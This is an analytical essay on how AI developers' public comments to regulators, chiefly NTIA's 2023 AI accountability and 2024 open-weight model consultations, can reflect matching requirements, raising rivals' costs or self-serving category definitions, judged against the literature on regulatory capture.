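# What AI companies' public comments to regulators reveal about strategic standard-setting

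## How agencies consult and how to read a company's comment

Public comments are written statements that companies, associations and individuals send to a government body when it asks for views on a rule or policy. Most US federal agencies post them on regulations.gov. Each consultation has its own file there, called a docket, which also holds the agency's notice. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies and counted 13,698 comments. They then removed very short submissions, form letters and duplicates, which left 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other kind of commenter.

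In a typical filing, a company says what a rule should require, whom it should cover and how it should define key terms. Each of those choices can help one company and hurt another, so the filings interest people who study strategic standard-setting, a firm's effort to shape a common rule to improve its own market position. Comments are useful evidence because they are public, dated and specific. Their weakness as evidence is that companies write them knowing that critics and competitors can read them.

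Six bodies, five American and one European, have held consultations that drew comments from companies that make or sell AI.

| Body | What it is | What it consulted on |
|---|---|---|
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | A Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy | AI accountability (2023); open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (2024) |
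| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | The White House office that oversees federal spending and management | How federal agencies use and buy AI |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The Commerce Department's standards laboratory; its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models | The security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (2026) |
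| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The regulator of drugs and medical devices | Which medical software counts as a device |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | The president's science office | The US AI Action Plan (2025) |
| European Commission | The EU's executive, which enforces the AI Act's rules on the largest models | Rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products |

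Only the FDA and the Commission can act directly against a company that breaks their rules on AI. The others advise, set voluntary standards or instruct other parts of government.

### What each kind of consultation obliges the body to do

The most demanding American procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then takes and considers written comments, and issues a final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The Act lets an agency skip the procedure for good cause, and it sets no minimum comment period. *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla 2011) examined 703 comment periods that agencies announced on twelve days in 2010 and found a median of 32 days, which is not long for a filer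 without a policy team.

The Act tells agencies only to consider comments. The duty to answer them came from the courts, as *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) recounts. For decades judges treated silence on a serious objection as a sign that the agency had decided arbitrarily. In 2015, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described the duty as part of the procedure itself, saying that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". A comment is significant, roughly, if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. This test is hard to apply in practice. Two appeals courts considered the same comment from a land conservancy on a tax rule, and one held that the Treasury had answered it too briefly while the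 other held that it had needed no answer.

Courts enforce the duty. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given a reasoned reply to the objection that the plan might stop being cost-effective if it covered fewer states. Justice Barrett, writing for four dissenters, found only one comment that raised the point, and thought even that one was ambiguous. So a company can use a comment on a proposed rule to prepare a lawsuit as well as to try to persuade the agency. Levin also reports the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's worry that well-funded groups can bombard an agency with material for strategic advantage. Wagner calls this danger "information capture", meaning control over a regulator's decisions through the volume or complexity of what it has to read.

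A request for information (RFI) or request for comment (RFC) carries none of this. An agency issues one before it has a proposal, or when it doesn't plan to make one, and usually lists questions. It doesn't have to reply to the commenters. It may publish a report that discusses their arguments at length, or a plan that never mentions them. The NTIA, OSTP and NIST consultations were of this kind.

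Guidance explains how an agency interprets existing law or will apply it. It is not binding in itself, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require notice and comment for guidance, and the Court confirmed in *Mortgage Bankers* that an agency may replace one interpretation of its own regulation with another without notice and comment. Many agencies consult on drafts anyway. Under a 2007 federal bulletin, which Levin cites, agencies were to invite comments on guidance with large economic effects and post their responses. The FDA takes comments on drafts of its more important guidance but does not have to answer each one. OMB's memoranda on AI are unusual because they bind federal agencies and affect companies only through what those agencies may buy and on what terms.

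The EU treaties require the European Commission to consult the parties concerned, and under its own guidelines it publishes a summary of their responses. EU law has no close equivalent of the American duty to answer each significant comment. The Commission's consultations on general-purpose models concerned guidelines and a voluntary code of practice under the AI Act, which is binding, so a reader can at least compare a company's requests with the Act's text.

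None of the consultations in the table was a notice-and-comment rulemaking, and AI dockets more widely look similar. Tran and colleagues included only dockets that led to a government response, and their examples of responses are guidance documents, white papers and reports. This limits what anyone can learn from the filings. When an agency makes a binding rule, a reader can compare a company's request with the proposed and final text, then look up the agency's stated reason for accepting or refusing it. After an RFI, there is often no binding text to compare with what the company asked for, and no stated reason.

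### Three ways a request can serve the company that makes it

A company may ask for a matching requirement, meaning a rule it already met when it filed its comment. It may ask for a rule that burdens competitors more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Or it may ask for a category definition that suits it. A category definition is the wording that determines which products, models or firms a rule covers. A single request can do all three.

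The economics behind the three patterns starts with George Stigler of the University of Chicago, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, so an established industry would rather have the state keep new firms out. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also want the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine.

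Stigler put the claim too strongly. A critic writing in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary objected to the words "as a rule" and to Stigler's habit of writing about "the industry" as though its members all wanted the same thing. The critic also pointed out that the United States dismantled much of its regulation of prices and market entry in airlines, trucking and other sectors in the decade or so after the article appeared. The objection about a single industry matters a good deal for AI, because a developer that sells access to a closed model and one that gives its model's weights away can want opposite things from the same rule.

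In the 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed costly regulations at the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected businesses to welcome his help in removing them, but some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives his explanation, now a standard one, using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays as an example. Baptists lobby for these laws openly and on principle, while bootleggers support them because they gain a day without legal competition. A well-built regulation can serve a private purpose while the public sees only its public one.

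Yandle's oldest example is also a clear case of a matching requirement. Thirteenth-century London weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to have London's dimensions, so only weavers elsewhere had to adapt. Yandle held that regulated firms generally seek rules that fit the way they already produce. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that publishes safety tests before each release and then asks for a law requiring every developer to do the same.

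A rule of that sort costs the company that proposes it little, but whether the company profits depends on how the rule affects competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983) modeled this formally in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, raising rivals' costs requires no period of losses. It can be profitable even if every rival stays in business, because firms with higher costs produce less and the market price rises. They also noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

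Their model has one large firm and many small ones. The large firm sells whatever part of market demand the small firms leave. If it keeps its output the same after the new rule takes effect, its profit is that output times the difference between price and average cost. It therefore gains if the rule raises the price it can charge at that output by more than it raises its average cost. This condition is sufficient for a gain, and the firm can usually increase its profit further by adjusting its output.

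How far the price rises depends on the small firms and on the customers. Write ΔMC for the increase in what it costs a small firm to produce one more unit, S′ for the slope of the small firms' supply (how much more they sell when the price goes up) and D′ for the slope of demand, which is negative. Holding the large firm's output fixed, the model gives

Δp = ΔMC × S′ / (S′ − D′)

If customers buy the same amount at any price, D′ is zero and the price rises by the small firms' full extra cost. If customers leave at the slightest increase, the price does not change and the large firm gains nothing. A company that wants to burden its rivals therefore has reason to worry about any good substitute that the rule would not cover.

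Many proposed AI rules would impose the same cost on every company, and such a cost works differently. Suppose a law required every developer to buy a yearly audit at a fixed price of $5 million. The audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for a company with $50 million. Neither company would pay more to serve one extra customer, so ΔMC is zero and the formula gives no price rise. But the audit would raise average cost, and Salop and Scheffman observed that a large enough increase in average cost makes some small firms leave the market and others decide never to enter. The large company gains if enough of them do so that it can raise its prices by more than 0.05% and keep its sales. A rise of 0.2% would bring in $20 million, against $5 million for the audit. If no rival leaves or stays away, the large company has spent $5 million for nothing. If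 the law exempts companies with less than $100 million in revenue, the small developer pays nothing and the large company loses its advantage.

Existing regulations have had effects like this. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug makers must prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective, and large established firms can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman does not conclude that the rules were bad. A rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, so showing that a proposal would hurt small developers does not settle whether it is good.

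A trucking rule from the early 1930s is a good example of how category definitions can affect competition. Stigler reported that Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. A truck that linked two stations competed with the railway, so the lower weight limit fell on the railway's competitors. AI rules need definitions too, and each one leaves some companies out. The rules often use a compute threshold, which is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which duties apply. Other definitions depend on a company's revenue, on whether it publishes its model's weights, or on whether it is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day.

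Sometimes a company proposes a line that leaves itself outside the rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term corrosive capture for cases in which firms get a rule weakened instead of getting one imposed on others, and they think most recent complaints about capture concern this form. Firms often use preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

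### Questions for a comment, and what the answers can prove

The three patterns suggest five questions about any filing.

1. What exactly did the company ask for? "Audits" can mean a review by its own staff or by an outside firm, and the costs differ greatly.
2. Did it already do this on the day it filed? A policy that it adopted six months later does not make the request a matching requirement.
3. Who would pay, and how much in proportion to their revenue?
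4. Who falls outside the definition it proposed?
5. What did the government body do afterwards? Even where it did what the company asked, the comment may not be the reason, and researchers disagree about how much comments change.

The answers don't prove strategy, even if the company asked for something it already did, smaller rivals would bear most of the cost, and the definition excluded its other products. A company that has run safety tests for years knows which ones work and may recommend them for that reason. A company whose leaders believe in testing will both run tests and want the law to require them. Expertise and sincere belief would produce the same match between request and practice as strategy would, so the match alone can't show which of them was the cause.

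Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. They say anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of that shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warns of tautology because every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will nearly always find some.

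One of Carpenter and Moss's examples comes very close to the matching requirement. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He inferred that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that this may be right, but the rule could also have lasted through inertia, because American policy is hard to change, or because the public liked it. Carpenter (2013) makes the point more generally in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. When research finds that agencies' decisions agree with an industry's wishes, the agreement may reflect ordinary representation, a sensible weighing of facts about the firms, or a policy that serves both the public's interest and the industry's.

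By this standard, a comment is good evidence of action but weak evidence of intent, because it contains only the reasons the company chose to give in public. On its own, it is not evidence of effect. Carpenter and Moss accept that this high standard may cause researchers to miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake. A claim of strategic commenting is also a smaller claim than one of capture, since a company can ask for a self-serving rule and be refused.

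Three kinds of observation help separate strategy from expertise and belief. The most telling is a request against the company's own interest, such as support for a duty that it does not yet meet and would find expensive. A company that comments sincerely should make some requests like this, while one acting purely on strategy should make very few. Such requests can still be strategic, because a company may offer a modest concession to head off a harsher rule, or endorse a costly idea that it knows won't be adopted.

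Consistency across venues is also useful evidence. A company that believes in outside audits should ask for them in Washington, in Brussels and in state capitals, and should not leave its trade association to argue the opposite. Consistency matters more in the request than in the argument for it. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a regulatory economist applied Yandle's theory to several administrations and found that the public-interest arguments that win can differ dramatically from one to the next. The White House changed hands in January 2025, between the NTIA's consultations and the one on the AI Action Plan, so new language in a company's later filings is to be expected and is less informative than a new request.

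The remaining clue is whether a company changes its position when its business changes. Yandle expected this of any firm that regulation protects. AT&T had long benefited from a protected telephone monopoly that also kept it out of other markets. Its attachment to the monopoly weakened when microwave, computer and satellite technology made those markets more attractive. If an AI company opposes limits on open-weight models while it releases them, then calls the same limits reasonable after it stops, self-interest explains the change better than principle. This isn't conclusive, since the company may have stopped releasing its models because it learned something about the risk. But a company that changed its mind because of evidence should be able to point to evidence that came before the change.

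## The 2023 NTIA request on AI accountability

NTIA's docket on AI accountability (NTIA-2023-0005) is a good place to examine these questions because four leading AI developers answered the same request by the same deadline and described their own safety practices in their answers.

On April 13, 2023, NTIA (2023) asked what measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, safe and trustworthy. Its 34 questions covered audits, assessments and certifications, including whether the government should require audits or licences. Comments closed on June 12, and NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447. About 1,250 came from individuals and 175 from organizations, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Companies and trade associations wrote about 48% of the organizations' comments.

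### What four developers asked for

Much of the argument was about two kinds of test, red-teaming and capability evaluations. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find out how it can misbehave. Capability evaluations measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as copying itself to other computers. The other dispute was over whether developers should need the government's permission to build the most capable foundation models, as Americans usually call general-purpose models.

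The OpenAI and Anthropic positions below come from the companies' own filings, *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) and *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023). The Microsoft and Google positions come from two accounts of their filings, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* and Torres's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*.

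| | OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) | Anthropic (maker of Claude) | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Called it increasingly valuable, but did not ask for a mandate | A legal condition of releasing advanced models | Wider use of red-teaming, building on NIST's voluntary risk framework | Independent risk assessments for those who deploy high-risk systems |
| Capability evaluations | Important for accountability; it was building its own | Public money, standard tests and compulsory disclosure of methods and results | Research into better benchmarks | Agreed metrics and benchmarks |
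| Registration or licensing | Both, for future generations of the most capable models | Confidential registration of training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more | Licences for foundation models and for the firms that supply computing infrastructure | Neither among its main recommendations |
| Who should oversee AI | Left open | NIST for tests and standards; an unnamed government body for registration | A new regulator | Existing sector regulators, with guidance from NIST |

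Microsoft had endorsed the new regulator in a May 2023 policy blueprint. NTIA's eventual response to the comments, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), cites the blueprint alongside the filings. Google disagreed and wanted a body like NIST to inform each sector's regulators "rather than a 'Department of A.I.'" (Washington Examiner, *A ‘Department of AI’?*). Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued in OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* that AI would affect many sectors and that each needed regulators who understood it. The argument is serious, but it also suited Google, since NIST has no regulatory powers and the company would have faced no new enforcer.

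Google's filing also proposed a category definition. Torres reports that Google asked policymakers to distinguish generative AI from other kinds, so that new rules would not hinder Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate. A broad definition of AI would have put Google's most established products under rules that people were demanding because of chatbots. The distinction is technically reasonable, and Google had more to gain from it than a company like Anthropic, which had no such products.

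### Testing one request step by step

Checking for a matching requirement means comparing each part of a company's exact request with the company's practice on the day it filed. Anthropic's call for mandatory outside red-teaming is the best example, because Anthropic described both the request and its own practice in so much detail.

1. *What would the law require?* Outsiders would have to red-team an advanced model before its developer could release it. Either a central body such as NIST would run the tests or researchers would run them through access that the developer provided.
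2. *What did Anthropic do in June 2023?* It already used outside experts to probe its systems. Since November 2022 it had also worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether its model could "survive and spread" by copying itself and acquiring resources. It was building a tool that would let ARC give the model extra training without handling its weights.
3. *Which parts of the rule did that practice meet?* Outsiders were testing the model, so Anthropic met the central part. But it worked with a partner of its own choice, and nothing obliged it to finish the tests before a release. It also admitted that auditors still relied heavily on the labs' own staff.
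4. *Who else would have had to change?* OpenAI already recruited outside testers and gave them early access to systems in development, so the rule would have cost Anthropic's best-known rival little. Developers without such arrangements would have had to start from nothing, and Anthropic warned that helping auditors can take a lot of a lab's resources.
5. *Did Anthropic ask for anything that would have reduced the burden on others?* It did. It wanted good testing services to exist before the tests became compulsory, because almost all skilled red-teamers worked inside private labs. A developer with no red team of its own could then have complied.

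The match is partial because Anthropic wanted the law to require something it was mostly doing, but would have lost its freedom to choose the tester and to skip the test. Raising rivals' costs is a weaker explanation, given the answers to the last two questions.

The same comparison gives mixed results for the other main requests. In the table below, a system card or model card is a developer's document describing a system's performance and risks.

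| Request | The company's practice in June 2023 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a government licence to build the most capable models | No such licence existed | No |
| OpenAI: risk assessments and safeguards as conditions of the licence | Tested systems before deployment, had published two system cards (for GPT-4 and DALL-E 2) and enforced usage policies | Mostly |
| Anthropic: registration of large training runs | Described no such reports to government | No |
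| Anthropic: disclosure of evaluation methods and results | Had published some evaluation research; promised model cards for future releases | Partly |
| Microsoft: impact assessments and red-teaming | Did both under its Responsible AI program | Yes |
| Microsoft: licences for foundation models and infrastructure | No such licences existed | No |
| Google: independent risk assessments of high-risk systems | Ran its own risk assessments and fairness evaluations | Partly |

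A "no" for licensing is less informative than it seems, because no company can already hold a licence that the government has not created. The useful comparison is between a company's existing practices and the licence's conditions. OpenAI suggested that licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards, and it already did much of this. Some of the practices it described, such as monitoring users and suspending their accounts, work only if the developer runs the model itself, so developers of open-weight models would have struggled to get a licence based on them.

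Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have needed a licence for a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". A small company building something no better than an approved model would not have needed one, which complicates the usual suspicion that OpenAI wanted to keep small firms out. The rule would have applied to OpenAI's own next model, and to any challenger's model once it threatened to overtake OpenAI's. Whether that would have helped OpenAI depends on how the licensing body treated newcomers, and OpenAI left the design of the system open.

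Anthropic's proposed registration threshold would have placed little burden on any company at first. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, 10^26, to decide which models had to be reported to the government, and Goodman describes the models that the order covered as "more capable than any yet released". Anthropic called the number a rough proxy to use until better tests existed. Elsewhere in the same filing, it argued that rules should be based on what a model can do rather than mainly on computing power. That preference fits Anthropic's commercial position, since the company was already good at evaluations, but it also fits the fact that computing power is a poor measure of danger.

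### Requests that self-interest explains badly

Microsoft, one of the largest infrastructure providers, wanted such providers to be licensed. It took similar positions elsewhere. In a list of voluntary commitments from July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to support a licensing regime for highly capable models and wider "know-your-customer" checks, which require providers to know who is using their systems. In Senate testimony that September, Smith (2023), the company's president, asked for laws requiring these checks and "safety brakes" on capable models that run critical infrastructure. This consistency is evidence that Microsoft was sincere, although a large cloud company could also bear the cost of a licence more easily than a small one.

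Anthropic asked for more. It requested legal protection for whistleblowers, suggested penalties for companies that fail to evaluate their models and disclose the risks, and raised the possibility of on-site compliance monitoring. It also wanted public money for a national computing resource for researchers, arguing that otherwise "a handful of private actors" would control AI development. Although it said that it led research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, it advised the government not to require interpretable models. Anthropic could not have met that requirement itself, so its advice is only weak evidence that it passed up a chance to burden competitors.

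Other requests in the filing would clearly have helped Anthropic. The company opposed making developers liable for every harm their models cause, asked for guidance on how labs could cooperate without breaking antitrust law, and suggested new property rights in AI output that might belong to the developer or the user.

OpenAI is the oddest case because it didn't ask for a rule requiring outside testers. It already used them, so such a rule would have burdened competitors while requiring little new of OpenAI. Instead, it said that the choice of auditors and the standards they should apply needed more work, and it supported voluntary commitments on testing before release. Perhaps it preferred to keep its discretion, which is also self-interested, but not in the way critics of licensing had in mind.

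### Smaller firms, trade associations and the public

Critics of licensing thought it would protect the companies proposing it. R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* recounts the free-market think tank's warning that developers would have to go through a "convoluted and costly certification process" before they could sell anything. The head of Splyt, a small mobility company, asked NTIA to keep start-ups in mind, because heavy rules slow them down and penalties hit them hard. Some advocates of strict regulation shared the worry. In a framework quoted by Goodman, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three groups critical of the industry, warn that regimes built mainly on audits tend to strengthen industry leaders and "overburden small businesses".

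The strength of this argument depends on which models would need a licence. Anthropic told NTIA that only a small number of well-funded companies could develop large language models, and that a model's weights might represent tens of millions of dollars of computing. A licence required only for models beyond the current frontier would therefore have excluded few firms that could otherwise afford to build them. A licence required for every foundation model would also have affected university groups and small companies. One comment from three individuals proposed scaling the requirements to a company's revenue as a remedy.

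The trade associations asked for much less than Microsoft or Anthropic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted risk-based rules that filled gaps in existing law, and Goodman lists it among the commenters who thought voluntary audits would be enough. Business Roundtable (2023), whose members include some of the world's largest AI developers, asked NTIA to build on voluntary standards and encourage companies to assess themselves. A developer can thus ask for regulation in its own name while an association it funds argues against it. This need not be deliberate, because the associations also represent banks, retailers and manufacturers that mainly use AI rather than develop it.

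*Where are the good policy ideas?*, by Imbue, an AI company that also filed a comment, gives the fullest account of the rest of the docket. It counts 52 comments from corporations, 31 from industry groups, 76 from nonprofits, 27 from academic groups and 1,262 from individuals. Imbue found that a surprising number of submissions, particularly from corporations, treated the government's main job as supporting the companies' existing practices. One of its examples comes close to a company simply requesting a rule that matches what it already does. ADP, a payroll and human-resources company, asked for self-regulation along the lines of NIST's framework, which it said it was already implementing. Twenty corporations used the phrase "risk-based", and Imbue was the only one of them to oppose the idea. It preferred to make companies legally responsible for the harm their products do, so its criticism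 of the other filings is partly an argument for its own proposal.

Individuals wrote about different things. Imbue's *The need for trust* used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each of roughly 1,200 individual comments, and checked the answers against those of Imbue's staff and crowd workers. Three quarters of the comments called for regulation. Copyright and personal income were the most common worries, well ahead of discrimination or uncontrollable AI. The sample is skewed, since 21% of the commenters described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6% of the American workforce. But NTIA's own reading also showed widespread concern about copyright, with about 47% of individuals objecting to companies training AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit.

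### What NTIA recommended and what came of it

Goodman's report, published in March 2024, has eight recommendations. The strongest is that federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed", in some cases before release. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, compared these with the financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). But NTIA conceded that auditing all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible because the "ecosystem for AI audits is still immature", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*.

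NTIA agreed with much of what Anthropic proposed. It accepted that outside testing should sometimes be compulsory, and that the country first needed more auditors, better standards and public computing resources. But Anthropic wanted duties to depend mainly on a model's capabilities, while NTIA defined high risk by the danger to people's rights or safety in a particular use. NTIA also supported Microsoft's proposed registry of high-risk systems, and its advice that federal contractors should follow recognized risk practices resembles a proposal in Microsoft's blueprint. NTIA adopted less of Google's plan. It supported both sector regulators and a central capacity, but declined to say whether that capacity should sit in an existing agency or a new one.

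NTIA's eight recommendations left out the companies' most striking requests: a licence requirement for building highly capable models, a register of training runs, and new antitrust guidance. NTIA did accept compulsory certification for some high-risk systems, and the executive order had partly dealt with the register. NTIA also left copyright, the largest concern among individual commenters, to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office.

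It is hard to credit any of this to the companies, because many nonprofits and researchers also asked for compulsory audits and NTIA doesn't say which comments persuaded it. Some people in the policy world thought NTIA had gone too far. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), said that voluntary frameworks were more adaptable and that companies should hire developers instead of "auditors and lawyers".

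NTIA could only advise. Its main recommendation concerned independent audits, but when the administration changed in January 2025, neither Congress nor any federal agency had made them a general requirement for AI developers. That month, President Trump revoked the executive order that several of the recommendations relied on. The White House could act more easily on the advice about contractors because it can set terms for government purchases without Congress. OMB had published draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI in November 2023, four months before NTIA reported.

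## The 2024 NTIA request on open-weight models

In the same executive order of October 2023, President Biden gave NTIA a narrower subject for its next AI consultation. He asked for advice on open-weight models, including whether they needed their own rules. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on a powerful enough computer without the developer's knowledge.

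NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out on February 21, with comments due on March 27. Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters and is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. NTIA asked when the weights of such a model count as "widely available", and suggested distribution to 10,000 or a million entities as possible thresholds. It also asked how the risks compare with those of closed models, what could limit access to weights, and whether the order's figure of 10^26 FLOP would remain a useful measure of risk.

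### Who would pay for a restriction

A developer that sells access keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. The developer can monitor those requests, block an abusive customer, and change or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up these controls. Other people can also fine-tune the published model (train it further on their own data), which can remove its safeguards.

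A rule can therefore formally apply to both kinds of developer but burden only one. Suppose a law required every developer to cut off users who try to build weapons. An API seller could comply by closing accounts, as it already does. A developer that had published its weights could not comply, so the law would in effect forbid publication. Start-ups that build on free weights would then have to buy access, most likely from the API sellers. Free weights also limit what API sellers can charge, so a ban would remove that limit as well as raise a competitor's costs.

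If API sellers used the docket to raise rivals' costs, we would expect them to have asked for restrictions on releasing weights, with thresholds low enough to cover the models that competed with their own. We would expect companies that release weights to have opposed any restriction, whether from conviction or self-interest, so their opposition reveals little and the API sellers' requests are the better test.

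### What the companies asked for

Meta (2024), which had released the weights of its Llama 2 model, defended open release in a 47-page comment. Hugging Face (2024) operated the most widely used site for sharing models. OpenAI (2024) mainly sold access to its models through ChatGPT and its API. Google, which submitted *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), both sold access to Gemini, its most capable model, and had released two small open-weight models called Gemma on the day NTIA published its request.

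| | Restrictions on releasing weights | Meaning of "open" or "widely available" | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | As few as possible; common standards for open and closed models | Openness is a spectrum; "widely available" should mean frontier models that anyone can download | Not a useful proxy for risk over time |
| Hugging Face | No general limit; duties should depend on the use and the mode of deployment | "Open" covers the data, the trained model and the means of training and deployment; "widely available" concerns how varied the people with access are | No threshold based on a single measure; start with voluntary reporting |
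| OpenAI | No ban; developers of very expensive models should test for catastrophic risk before any release | Proposed no definition | Proposed no FLOP figure; drew its line at development costs of hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Google | Caution about imposing any yet; a presumption against releasing some future models | A gradient of access; the two terms mean the same | Capabilities first, with computing power as a possible supplement at the frontier |

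IBM and Microsoft also filed comments. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, IBM asked NTIA to protect the benefits of open innovation. Microsoft wanted policies that would support a "healthy and responsible open source AI ecosystem", with adjustments for particular risks that minimized harm to research. The Open Source Initiative's list of notable comments omits Anthropic, but it also omits OpenAI, which did file, so the omission is not evidence that Anthropic didn't file.

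### Definitions of openness

Meta took its definition of "widely available" from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose guidance sorts models by capability and by how developers release them. Meta had helped write that guidance, and its head of AI research was vice-chair of the Partnership's board. Under Meta's definition, a model with a million downloads would not count as widely available if it was less capable than frontier models. Any rule that used the term would therefore have excluded most open models, including nearly all those from small developers. The definition would not have exempted Meta's own models for long, since Meta was trying to build frontier models.

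Hugging Face's definition of "open" was much less convenient for Meta. Meta called Llama 2 open source but did not publish the training data, so the model was only partly open under Hugging Face's definition, which included data. Meta told NTIA that developers should decide separately how open to make each component, and that nobody should force them to hand over their datasets. Both companies opposed restrictions on weights, but each wanted a definition of openness that suited it.

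Google put Llama 2 and Gemma in the same category, "full weights access", and argued that an open model could still come with limits on its use. Gemma's licence contained such limits. The executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models also suited Google, because the two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, were too small to meet it. Google could therefore recommend caution about releasing large models without affecting any Gemma model it had released.

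### Were the API sellers trying to raise rivals' costs?

Google's filing fits that explanation best. It suggested guidelines under which a developer would release the weights of its most capable model only after offering the model through a controlled channel such as an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". Google already sold its best model this way, so it would have had nothing to change. A developer with no API business would have had to build one, or pay a cloud company to run the model, before releasing the weights. Google also wanted a "strong presumption" against releasing the weights of future models with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or copying themselves.

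Google's filing also asked policymakers to promote SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, as a national standard. This smaller request follows the matching pattern closely, because Google had used an internal version of SLSA for about a decade.

But Google did not ask for restrictions on the models that existed in 2024. It judged that the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed their risks, and it advised the Commerce Department to be cautious about limiting releases until there were more precise definitions. It also wanted the company closest to the end user to bear legal responsibility for misuse in most cases. That rule would have protected Meta as much as Google, which makes Gemma, so Google is unlikely to have been set on burdening Meta.

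There is also a good safety case for Google's waiting period, because a developer can withdraw a model from an API when someone discovers a new danger but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta accepted part of this argument. It told NTIA that giving researchers access first may be right for some highly advanced models, and it had withheld the weights of Audiobox, an audio model, because people could use it to impersonate others.

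OpenAI's main proposal looks neutral between open and closed models. Developers of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more would assess them for catastrophic risk and, if the risk was high, add safeguards before releasing them in any form. OpenAI was already doing this under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that rates models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

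The effect would still have been unequal. If tests showed that a model was dangerous, OpenAI could keep selling access to it behind filters and account checks. Meta could not rely on safeguards that a user with the weights can remove, so it might have had to keep the model to itself. OpenAI acknowledged the difference, and also said that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious user could modify it, which makes the tests harder to pass.

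The cost threshold works in the opposite direction, because it would have exempted most of OpenAI's smaller rivals, which a fixed cost burdens most. Hugging Face cited a report that Databricks, a data company, had trained a competitive open model for about $10 million. OpenAI's proposal would have exempted Databricks from the assessment but not Meta, which cited an estimate that the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion each to train. So if OpenAI wanted to burden a rival, it chose Meta, which could most easily afford the assessment.

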